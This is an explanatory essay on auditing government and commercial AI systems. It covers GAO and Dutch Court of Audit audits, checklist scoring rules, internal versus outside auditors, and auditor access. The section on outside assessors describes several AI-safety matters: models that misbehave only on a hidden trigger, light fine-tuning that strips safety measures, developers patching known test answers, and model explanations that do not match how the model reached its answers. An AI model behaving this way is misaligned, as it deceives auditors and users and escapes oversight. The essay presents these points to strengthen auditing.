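Even a perfect set of records shows only that caseworkers typed in a reason. GAO treats a control as deficient if the person performing it lacks the competence or authority to do it well. With the agency's agreement, an auditor could add some flags known to be wrong to the queue and count how many the caseworkers release. A low number of successful appeals would be weaker evidence that the review works. Similarly, according to GAO's manual, finding no errors in an account's figures does not show that the controls over them work.

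### Writing the finding

In this audit, 56 of the 59 refusals comply. In two of the other three, the caseworker entered the reason after the refusal had gone out, and the agency can't find the file for the third. Under the Yellow Book, a finding has four elements: the criterion, the condition (what the auditor found), the cause and the effect.

| Element | Errors by the model | Human review |
|---|---|---|
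| Criterion | Less than 4% of honest claims flagged, including the upper end of the 95% interval | A caseworker records a reason before every refusal, with a failure rate shown to be below 5% |
| Condition | 70 of 2,000 flagged: 3.5%, with an interval of 2.7% to 4.3% | Three failures in 59 refusals: two late entries and one missing file |
| Cause | Nobody has retested the model since launch, and most of the extra errors involve people with several employers, who were rare in the old test data | The case software lets staff send a refusal while the reason field is empty |
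| Effect | About 6,650 honest claimants a year wait for their money, against 3,800 at the developer's rate | Some people may lose benefits on the strength of a flag alone |

The cause is usually the hardest element to establish. GAO suggests that auditors ask whether the evidence convincingly shows that the stated cause is the key factor. An auditor could easily blame the late entries on "staff error" and recommend more training. But an auditor who tries the software and finds that it accepts an empty field can recommend a change that makes the error impossible. Not every audit needs all four elements. If the agency had only asked whether caseworkers follow the rule, the condition would be enough to answer the question.

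The auditor also has to rate how serious each finding is. GAO considers the likely size of the impact, the probability that it will occur and the nature of the deficiency, such as whether it involves fraud. Auditors consider deficiencies together as well as singly. In this example, the model makes more mistakes than the developer reported, and the review that should catch them sometimes happens too late, so each problem makes the other more serious.

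Three failures in a sample of 59 are too few for a good estimate of the overall rate. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 70 to 1,000 of the year's refusals. The report should give that range, because "5% of refusals" alone would suggest more precision than the sample supports.

### How the scoring rule decides the result

Managers and buyers often want one number for the whole checklist. GAO's list has no rule for combining the answers, so whoever adds them up has to invent one, and that rule can affect the result more than the evidence does. For example, if every practice counts equally and the pass mark is 80%, an agency that meets 30 of GAO's 31 practices passes even if the one it fails is human supervision.

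| Scoring rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 30/31 | 97%, pass |
| Human supervision counts five times | 30/35 | 86%, pass |
| Human supervision counts eight times | 30/38 | 79%, fail |
| Human supervision is mandatory | No calculation needed | Fail |

A simple average of checklist scores weights every item equally and lets high scores offset low ones. This is reasonable for tracking an organisation's progress from year to year, but it makes little sense for deciding whether to deploy a system, because thorough documentation doesn't help a claimant whose file nobody read.

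Weighting the items does not fix this, because an organisation can still offset a failure with enough points elsewhere. In the table, the verdict changes somewhere between a weight of seven and a weight of eight for human supervision, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that human supervision is exactly eight times as important as a record of data sources.

Mandatory items avoid the problem because no other answer can offset a failure on them. However, the more items are mandatory, the more likely a sound organisation is to fail by mistake. If all 31 items were mandatory, and each test had an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound organisation, only about 20% of sound organisations would pass, compared with 86% if three items were mandatory. It seems best to make only the few items mandatory whose failure would be decisive on its own, and to report the other results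 individually, without a total score.

Excluding items can distort the result too. An agency that meets 20 of 31 items scores 65%, but if it persuades the auditor that six of its failures are "not applicable", it scores 20 out of 25, or 80%. Dropping items that the auditor could not assess similarly rewards an agency for losing its records, and counting them as met rewards it even more. The report should list these items separately, and an agency should not pass if a mandatory item lacks evidence.

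### Audits with criteria fixed in advance

In the benefits example, the auditor wrote the criteria for one client. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", with criteria that are standardised and public before the audit begins. The idea comes from financial auditing, where investors can rely on an opinion partly because they know which rules the auditor applied. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which sells such audits, so they have practical experience and also a commercial interest.

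By their definition, a criterion must be clear enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. The system complies only if it satisfies every criterion.

Lam and colleagues developed audit criteria for New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools. Their 14 criteria cover the statistical analysis of bias, governance and risk assessment, and 38 sub-criteria specify the evidence. The governance criteria require the company to have a person or committee accountable for the risk of bias, to define their duties, and to show that they carried out those duties before the audit started. The last requirement goes further than GAO's procedures on roles.

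The audit itself has five stages:

1. The auditor establishes what the system is and how people use it.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for instance by checking official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that states whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
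5. The system receives a certification that shows the outcome.

Under the framework, auditors can test a system themselves (direct assessment) or check the quality of the company's own analysis (indirect verification). The hiring criteria use indirect verification, which is cheaper when a company has dozens of systems and its own audit team, but the paper acknowledges that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. At the benefits agency, indirect verification could have ended once the auditor successfully reran the developer's test. The auditor found the higher error rate only by drawing a fresh sample.

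The form of the opinion is less developed than the rest of the audit. A financial auditor can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that notes exceptions, an adverse one, or a disclaimer, which means the auditor expresses no opinion and explains why. Readers know roughly how to act on each. Lam and colleagues point out that AI auditing has no widely adopted equivalent, and that even a plain pass or fail can be hard to interpret. The closest they found is in the EU's rules for audits of large online platforms, where the outcome is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A disclaimer would be particularly useful for AI, because an auditor who can't get access to a vendor's model needs to say so in a way that nobody will mistake for a pass.

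Fixed criteria also leave more to judgement than the definition suggests. The hiring criteria use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If the ratio is below 0.8, the company must justify why the group is at a disadvantage, but it doesn't automatically fail the audit. The auditor decides whether the justification is adequate. Another sub-criterion requires the company to assess risks "in a sufficiently rigorous manner", and two competent auditors could disagree about what is sufficient. A later section covers experiments on how often assessors disagree.

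### Precise criteria and broad ones

Lam and colleagues warn that almost any system can satisfy audit rules that are too broad, while rules that are too restrictive turn the audit into a box-ticking exercise that misses the purpose of the law.

An organisation can meet a precise criterion, such as the benefits agency's 4% limit, without serving its purpose. The developer could raise the score at which the model flags a claim, so that it flags fewer honest people but also misses most of the fraud. The overall rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. If 5% of honest claimants have several employers, a model that wrongly flags 12% of them and 2.5% of everyone else has an overall rate of about 3%, and would pass with a sample of 2,000. Adding criteria can fix such problems, but only those that somebody has thought of.

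Broad criteria have the opposite weakness, and forensic science provides good evidence of it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a US standard for testing the software that crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. The paper treats every "shall" in the standard as a requirement, gives each the most permissive reading, and checks five published test reports from four laboratories against the resulting list. All five reports could count as compliant even though they fell short of the standard's own aims.

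The standard is meant to cover the analyst as well as the software. In real cases an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can distort the result, but two of the laboratories gave the software the true number. The omission is serious because analysts in another laboratory's tests underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples. Under the standard, laboratories should also use the failures they observe to set limits on the software's use, but the reports set none. Jin and colleagues trace these gaps partly to undefined terms and to verbs such as "address" and "consider", which let a laboratory comply by writing a paragraph, with little or no testing.

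The study was designed to find the largest possible gap. Three of the five reports were older than the standard and only one claimed to comply with it, so the study shows what the standard's wording permits, and a strict assessor might have rejected some of the reports. But courts do give weight to compliance, and a federal judge has already counted compliance with this standard in favour of admitting the software's results.

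Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum activities, and the steps in between, which makes the work precise without fixing every number. For the benefits agency, "consider the risk of unfair flags" could become a requirement to measure the error rate for each large group of claimants while caseworkers follow their normal routine, and to state in writing when staff must not rely on a flag. The auditor would still have to judge whether those limits were sensible, but the agency could no longer comply without running the test.

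## What did public auditors find when they applied these frameworks?

GAO published its first audit based on its own framework in February 2024. The audit examined a small Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tool called Automated PII Detection, where PII stands for personally identifiable information. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, runs a service through which companies and governments share reports of cyber threats in real time. Some reports contain names, email addresses or other personal details unrelated to the threat. The tool flags possible personal information, and an analyst removes what is unnecessary before CISA passes the report on.

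The auditors first had to establish which systems were AI. GAO started from the list of AI uses that DHS has to publish. DHS units had proposed 79 uses, and the department's technology office cut these to 21. Two were in cybersecurity, and GAO planned to audit both. In July 2023, ten months into the audit, CISA staff said that one of them, which helps users judge how far to trust a threat report, was not AI. The technology office had relied on the units to identify AI correctly, and argued that the system met the government's broad definition. CISA's engineers did not know how to get it removed from the public list, and it was still there that November.

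### Eleven practices and their ratings

GAO applied 11 of the framework's 31 practices to the remaining tool. It chose them to cover all four principles and to suit both an early stage of AI adoption and this particular use. Because the framework has no rating scale, GAO used a separate five-level scale. GAO rated a practice "fully implemented" if CISA's evidence showed that the agency had fully or largely addressed the practice's questions. The lower ratings were "mostly" (most questions addressed), "partially" (at least some), "minimally" (at least one) and "not implemented" (none).

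| Practice | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA consulted other agencies, companies and outside groups |
| Technical specifications | Fully | CISA documented what the tool should do and why |
| Compliance | Fully | CISA identified the relevant laws and reviewed privacy |
| Human supervision | Fully | Analysts had written procedures for reviewing flags |
| Clear goals | Mostly | Speed was a goal, but CISA had no metric for it |
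| Component documentation | Mostly | CISA could not show how it had optimised the settings |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially | General project roles existed, but none specific to the tool |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the wider service, not the tool |
| System documentation | Minimally | Few records of tests on the tool itself |
| Data sources | Not | No records of the data used to develop the tool |
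| Data reliability | Not | Officials knew of no assessment |

The two lowest ratings reflect missing evidence, and the data may have been fine. CISA officials thought the developers might have used made-up names, emails and Social Security numbers, but the developers had left, and the agency keeps records for only three years. The officials still considered the data adequate, but GAO could not confirm or refute this.

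GAO's choice of practices also limited what the audit could find. It left out those on performance metrics, assessing performance and bias in the system's results, one of which contains the framework's only instruction to run the model. GAO worked from documents and interviews and reported no tests of its own, so the ratings cover how well CISA documented and managed the tool, not how much personal information it catches.

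The top rating for human supervision is the one most likely to mislead. Staff used to check every threat report that might contain personal information, but there were too many. Since 2018 the tool has sent analysts only reports with more than one type of personal information, so a report with just a person's name could go out without review. GAO doesn't report how often this happens. One of the practice's questions is whether the organisation follows its own supervision procedures. GAO cites the written procedures and the policies for making analysts follow them, but no sample of completed reviews. These documents are reasonable evidence of how the review is designed, but only weak evidence of how it works in practice.

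### One practice from question to recommendation

The two questions under the system documentation practice are how fully the agency has documented the system's development, testing methods, metrics and results, and how fully those records cover limitations and corrective actions.

CISA gave GAO five test reports and seven "tickets" that recorded changes. Most of the testing involved the wider threat-sharing service. Only two of the reports were about the tool, one on its human review function and one on its own performance. CISA ran the performance tests after putting the 2018 version into use, and the report on them gave results but no limitations or corrective actions. CISA did have records showing that changes to the screening rules had reduced false positives (harmless items that the tool mistook for personal information).

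GAO rated the practice "minimally implemented". A senior official said existing DHS processes did not require this much documentation. GAO pointed to DHS's AI strategy, which commits its units to continually validating their systems' performance. It recommended that CISA document its testing methods, including limitations and corrective actions.

GAO's reasoning here is clear, and the finding is sound. But GAO had a performance report and published no error rate from it, so readers learn that CISA tested the tool late but not whether it performed well.

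### How GAO closed the eight recommendations

DHS agreed with all eight recommendations, and GAO has since marked every one "Closed – Implemented", citing work that DHS did between September 2024 and January 2025. GAO closed six of them based on a new document and two based on some kind of measurement.

| Recommendation | What GAO accepted | Basis | What it shows about the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
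| Verify the AI inventory | Guidance that assigns responsibility for accuracy | Document | Nothing, as it concerns the department's list |
| Measure progress on all goals | Metrics on a dashboard that analysts check monthly | Measurement | CISA now tracks its speed and false detections |
| Define roles | A document on roles and responsibilities | Document | Who is responsible for it |
| Document data sources | A design document on incoming threat data | Document | What it receives in use |
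| Assess data reliability | An assessment report on the tool's results | Measurement | CISA has checked its output |
| Document optimisation | Standard procedures | Document | How staff should tune it |
| Document testing | Standard procedures | Document | How staff should test it |
| Monitor the tool | A monitoring plan | Document | How and when staff should check it |

The documents are useful, particularly at an agency that had lost its records of how it built the tool. However, a monitoring plan written in December 2024 is not evidence that anyone has followed it. An auditor would have to return after six months or a year and ask for the logs.

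The closure on data sources is the least convincing. Originally, nobody could say what data the developers had used. As GAO describes it, the new document instead covers how threat reports flow from outside partners into the tool. It's hard to see what else CISA could have done about lost records without rebuilding the tool. Still, anyone who sees only "Closed – Implemented" will probably assume that CISA now knows where the development data came from.

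The two closed recommendations on measurement are better evidence. Before the audit, CISA had no metric for speed, and it now tracks the time from detection to dissemination. But GAO's summary gives no values for the metrics, so an outsider can't tell whether the tool is fast or accurate. The summary mentions a rate of false detections but not of missed ones, which matter more to the people named in the threat reports. CISA told GAO that it tests the tool on samples of personal information in various formats, and those tests could produce a rate of missed detections.

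GAO could have asked how often the tool misses personal information in threat reports. Suppose an auditor ran 299 randomly chosen threat reports, each known to contain personal information, through the tool. If the tool flagged them all, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such reports.

### Risk assessments and inventories

GAO's later reviews covered more agencies but were further removed from any working system. In December 2024, GAO examined 17 assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure, such as water, energy and banking. Nine federal agencies had written them under a 2023 executive order. GAO judged the assessments against six activities drawn from federal guidance, and none fully addressed all six.

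| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | Sources or constraints |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | Likelihood, which only one assessment included |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | A measure combining likelihood and impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 of 17 | One assessment had none |
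| Match those measures to risks | 0 of 17 | Ten assessments made no attempt |

The agencies had good excuses. They had 90 days and little data on how often AI fails in their sectors. Most also said that they had followed DHS's template, which did not ask for the three activities that no agency completed: estimating likelihood, evaluating the level of risk and matching measures to risks.

GAO made one recommendation, that DHS fix its guidance and template, and DHS agreed. The second round of assessments was due in January 2025, the same month the new administration rescinded the executive order. GAO's own method was also limited, because GAO gave assessments full credit for listing ways to reduce risk, such as a kill switch for a compromised system, whether or not they would work.

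In March 2026 GAO reported on the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth lacked basic facts such as whether the system was in operation. The IRS had suspended its quality reviews of the inventory in early 2025, and its AI governance team said it had lost over three-quarters of its staff.

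The omissions are more worrying than the incomplete entries. GAO found that the inventory left out several AI tools that help criminal investigators gather online information to build cases. It had earlier found that the IRS had not listed the AI that a contractor, ID.me, uses to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. An auditor who drew a sample from this inventory could not have picked these systems, which are among those most likely to harm someone if they go wrong.

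GAO also used its framework as a criterion here. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now use it to choose taxpayers for ordinary audits. All three uses shared one entry. GAO argued for separate entries, citing the framework's advice to reassess a system before extending it to a new context. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had a similar goal. GAO has the better argument, because the risks to taxpayers may differ between programmes, but the framework has no rule for deciding when to count uses separately. The IRS nevertheless agreed with all eight of the report's recommendations.

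### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021), the Dutch counterpart of GAO, wrote its own framework for auditing algorithms, which pairs each risk with a question. For the risk of unlawful access, for example, auditors ask whether the organisation changes access rights as soon as an employee leaves or moves to another job. The framework has eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and data, 15 on privacy and more on IT management. All four themes also cover ethical principles.

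The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) applied this framework to nine algorithms in use. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or not effective, based on documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. They then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant high risk unless the context or some other safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element, however well it scored elsewhere. This gave the Dutch auditors a rule for reaching an overall verdict, which GAO's framework lacks.

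| What the algorithm does | User | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helps judge medical fitness to drive | Driver testing office | Met the requirements |
| Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Fine collection agency | Met the requirements |
| Sends municipalities signals for welfare checks | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Met the requirements |
| Scores applications for Covid-19 business support | Enterprise agency | Failed, mainly on IT management |
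| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Benefits office | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Assesses claims for state pensions | Social Insurance Bank | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Police | Failed on several counts |
| Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Migration directorate | Failed on several counts |
| Checks the quality of passport photos | Identity data office | Failed on several counts |

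The three algorithms that met the requirements were all technically simple. The two complex ones, used for passport photos and crime forecasting, both failed. The Court chose algorithms it thought were likely to have problems, so the result of three out of nine can't be used to estimate how many Dutch government algorithms are sound. The Court also warned against drawing general conclusions about the government from the results.

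The most common failure was in access control and had little to do with AI. Six organisations could not tell whether only the staff who needed the algorithm and its data had access to them. This gap was serious at the benefits office, whose automated rules calculate €15.8 billion in benefits a year for 5.7 million households, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Those rules include the housing benefit rules that the Court audited.

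Outsourcing caused other failures. The identity data office had bought its photo checker without clear agreements about the algorithm. It did not know which variables the software used and could not verify that the checker still worked properly. Neither the office nor the police had carried out a privacy impact assessment, and the police had also collected nationality data that they did not use in their calculations.

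The Netherlands Court of Audit's method was of limited use for detecting bias. The Court asks whether the data contain unwanted bias, which is hard to answer without measurement. It was able to look at most of the models, but it reports no comparison of results between groups. It found that most of the organisations did not check for bias, and concluded that it could not rule bias out. The audit showed that nobody knew whether the photo checker rejects people of some nationalities more often, but it did not answer that question. Even the successful audits lack this kind of measurement. The Court credited the fine collection agency with regular monitoring of availability, performance and disruptions, and with a written agreement on service quality from the vehicle authority that supplies its data, but it gives no figure for fines sent to the wrong person.

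### What happened after the Dutch audit

The minister responsible for digital affairs asked the departments' own IT and privacy officers whether they could responsibly keep using the six algorithms that had failed. The officers said they could, and the minister accepted this while the organisations worked on the problems. Several organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses from the police and the migration directorate worrying and said it had based its framework on existing laws and standards.

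The police kept their crime forecasting system for another three and a half years. According to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* page, they phased it out from 1 December 2025 after their own evaluation. The Court's criticism may have contributed, but the page does not mention it.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has kept auditing, at a rate of three algorithms a year, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the government to parliament. That is slow given the number of systems. In October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). About half had not had a proper risk assessment, and only 5% were in the public register. Government organisations had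 rated 30 systems as high-risk, but the Court noted that they have an incentive to avoid that rating because it brings strict duties under the EU's AI Act.

### Missing records and wrong results

These audits were good at finding things that should have existed but didn't. CISA had no complete list of who was responsible for its tool, the Dutch identity data office had no useful agreement with its supplier, and the IRS had no entry for its criminal investigators' software. An auditor can confirm such gaps by asking for the record, and the organisation can rarely dispute the result. The gaps are also fairly easy to fix, which helps explain why DHS could act on eight recommendations within a year.

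None of the audits reported an error rate that the auditors had measured themselves. The auditors did not test whether CISA's tool lets personal information through, or whether the police forecasts sent officers back to neighbourhoods they had already patrolled heavily. An agency could therefore fix every finding and still have an inaccurate system. This is more a limit on what anyone can conclude from the audits than a failure of the audits, because GAO and the Court mostly set out to examine how agencies manage AI.

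A later Dutch inspection examined a system's results and found an error rate that checklist items about roles or documentation could not have revealed. The probation service uses an algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year to help assess whether someone is likely to reoffend, and judges use the resulting reports in sentencing. Inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

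Seena Fazel, who helped develop OxRec, a risk tool the service uses, disputed the inspectors' figure, telling the NL Times (2026) that they had overstated the effect. Fazel's team used simulated data for 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. Both figures could be right, because a system can make small errors in many cases. A small average can also hide large errors for a few people, and simulated data is weaker evidence than real case files. To settle the dispute, the two sides would need to agree on how large an error must be to count.

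## Who should apply the checklist, internal teams or outside assessors?

Most AI developers can choose a more lenient auditor, unlike the agencies that GAO and the Netherlands Court of Audit examined. They have their own employees assess a system, or they hire an outside firm. Employees can see almost everything but depend on the company for their jobs. An outside firm is freer to criticise, but it may see only the system's outputs, and it has a reason to keep a paying client happy.

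### Internal audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues, all but one of whom worked at Google, set out a detailed method for internal AI audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). In their method, a dedicated audit team examines a product before launch and judges it against the company's own AI principles. The paper follows a fictional consultancy with two projects: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

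| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the intended use and who might suffer harm | Product requirements and a statement of principles (from the product team); ethical review and social impact assessment (from the auditors) |
| Mapping | Trace who built what, interview staff and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; overview of the system; interview records |
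| Artifact collection | Check that the required documents exist | Audit checklist (from the auditors); descriptions of the model and its data (ideally from the product team) |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, starting with the worst risks | Test results; chart of each risk's likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | Plan for reducing risks (written jointly); file on the system's development; summary report |

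The auditors list possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety engineering for working out how a design could fail and what each failure would do. If the abuse tool flags too many families, it could separate some that would have recovered, and if it flags too few, a child could die. The smile detector could exclude people with autism or people from cultures where people are expected to look serious in photographs. In the example, the consultancy can launch the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and letting customers opt in, but it may cancel the abuse tool. An outside assessor who arrives after launch can't prevent the first harms.

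The checklist here is only an inventory of documents that must exist before the audit review can begin. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions in checklists for designers and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead.

The method has some gaps that a company could exploit. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them themselves and then rely on their own work as evidence. Raji and colleagues ask how close a model's error rates for different groups must be, but don't set a threshold. They also don't specify how a company decides which systems to audit, so a risky product may never reach the audit team. The paper describes well what an internal audit could involve, but both of its example projects are invented, so it provides no evidence that such audits prevent harm.

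### Builders, risk staff and internal auditors

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, bases its AI auditing framework on its Three Lines Model. The people who build and run a system form the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk, compliance and security specialists form the second line, and they set rules and challenge the builders. Internal auditors form the third line. They check the work of the other two and answer to the board, not to the managers they audit.

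At the fictional benefits agency, the team that runs the model would measure its error rate, the risk office would set the 4% limit, and an internal auditor would draw the fresh sample. Many companies have an "AI ethics" team that advises on design and also reviews the finished product. Under the Three Lines Model, that team belongs to the second line and shouldn't give the final opinion. The auditors in Raji and colleagues' framework also come close to doing second-line work when they write missing records or help draft the risk-reduction plan.

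Reporting to the board protects an internal auditor from pressure by product managers, but not from company leaders who don't want to hear the findings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked publication of their critiques of large language models, which later proved central to its products. It also cites reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. These cases involved research staff, not a formal third line, so they are better evidence of the pressure on employees than of how internal audit performs.

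Internal teams may also test the wrong things. A company that sells software to the police will pay attention to what officers want, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol may have different concerns. Even an honest internal audit against the company's own principles could miss those concerns.

### What outside assessors can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by what the auditor can see and do.

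| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Chooses inputs and sees the outputs | Standard test sets and hand-written attacks |
| Some internals ("grey-box") | Limited internal information, such as the probability of each possible output | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Full internals ("white-box") | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks, study of what the model represents, and searches for hidden abilities |
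| Records and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results and help from developers | Checks on data and methods, and tests aimed at what the developer missed |

They argue against relying on queries mainly because an AI system has too many possible inputs to try. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears, and one input in a million contains it. An auditor who sends 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of finding the problem. An auditor with access to the model's internals can search for failures using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. Several of the most effective attacks on leading closed models at the time began as white-box attacks on open ones.

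Further training can also reveal abilities that the developer tried to remove. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a query-only audit may therefore still be dangerous if its weights leak or customers can retrain it.

Querying a system is also a poor way to find the causes of its behavior. An auditor who can't examine the system's parts separately may be unable to tell whether the model declined a request or a filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation tends not to match how the model reached it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

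Auditors can also use records of a system's training data and internal evaluations. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Results from internal evaluations let an auditor focus on what the developer hasn't tested.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum access for an informative audit, because they provide concrete evidence about the specific system. Queries also work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same version the public uses, with the same settings and filters.

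The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, and the right level of access depends on the claim being checked. To estimate how often the benefits model wrongly flags honest claimants, an auditor needs queries, a random sample of claims and the agency's case files. The model's weights would add little. A random sample of ordinary conversations can't support a claim that nobody can make a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, because that claim concerns the worst case. Even full internal access may not be enough, since a search that finds nothing may have used a weak method. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, whose testing business would benefit from better access, though this doesn't make their technical argument wrong.

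Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers, or having auditors work in secure rooms on site. On-site access to sensitive technology has precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Contracts can also require confidentiality. Casper and colleagues add that auditors may pose less risk than a company's own employees, whom rival developers regularly try to hire.

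In January 2024, as far as the public knew, developers only let outside auditors query their systems and see limited documents. Lawmakers have since begun to address access. Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual audits of frontier developers, includes rules on access, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California's two new laws on AI auditors give them no right of access. However, one of the laws requires auditors to report any material gaps in access, which helps readers judge how much to trust an auditor's opinion.

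### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether it matters who hires the auditor comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid.

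The rules of this system included serious safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than the pollution readings would have cost, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them.

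All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. In each region, the researchers randomly selected half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
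- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Late in the second year, the same agencies took readings at a random sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. The problem was worse for some pollutants, such as particulate matter. In a research summary, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants as over the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%.

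Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new system. Replacing bad auditors with good ones therefore can't explain the result.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system about six months after the last audit, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. This is plausible, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

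The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed or whether central payment alone would fix an audit market. Nonexperimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped in the second year.

### Would it work for AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. Still, AI developers who hire and pay their auditors create the same conflict of interest as the plants did, so the experiment is good reason to expect some bias in the client's favour. It doesn't show how large that bias would be.

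Repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, a second inspector could measure the same pollutant at the same place. Similarly, a second firm could check the benefits model's error rate by rerunning a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But repeat checks would work badly for an item such as "roles and responsibilities are clear". Two honest assessors could disagree about that, so paying them to agree could just teach them to give the safest answer.

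Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors, which may exist for hiring tools but is less likely to exist for the most advanced models. Even an accurate report won't change much unless someone acts on it. In Gujarat, the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. An AI developer that receives a confidential report and faces no penalty has much less reason to respond.

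### Lessons from other audit systems

"Third-party" can describe many arrangements, so *Outsider Oversight* divides the design of an audit system into five features, listed here with a question for each.

| Feature | What to ask about an AI audit |
|---|---|
| Target and scope | Who decides which systems face an audit, and on what criteria? |
| Independence | Who selects and pays the auditor, and must the client change auditors? |
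| Privileges | Does the auditor have access to the system and protection against retaliation? |
| Professional standards | What methods and qualifications must the auditor have? |
| Action afterwards | Who sees the results, and does anyone have to respond? |

Raji and colleagues applied these features to audits in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields. Public agencies inspect nursing homes in the United States, while private parties test children's toys. Both are third-party audits, but whether the audited company pays usually depends on whether the auditor is public or private.

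Outside auditors can also miss problems they don't test for, even when they have independence and access. NIST had both, but it tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after an outside research project exposed such differences. NIST found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people.

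Companies can also misuse an audit's results or methods. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, based on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the accuracy claim was correct, it did not resolve the legal objections to how Clearview had collected people's photographs.

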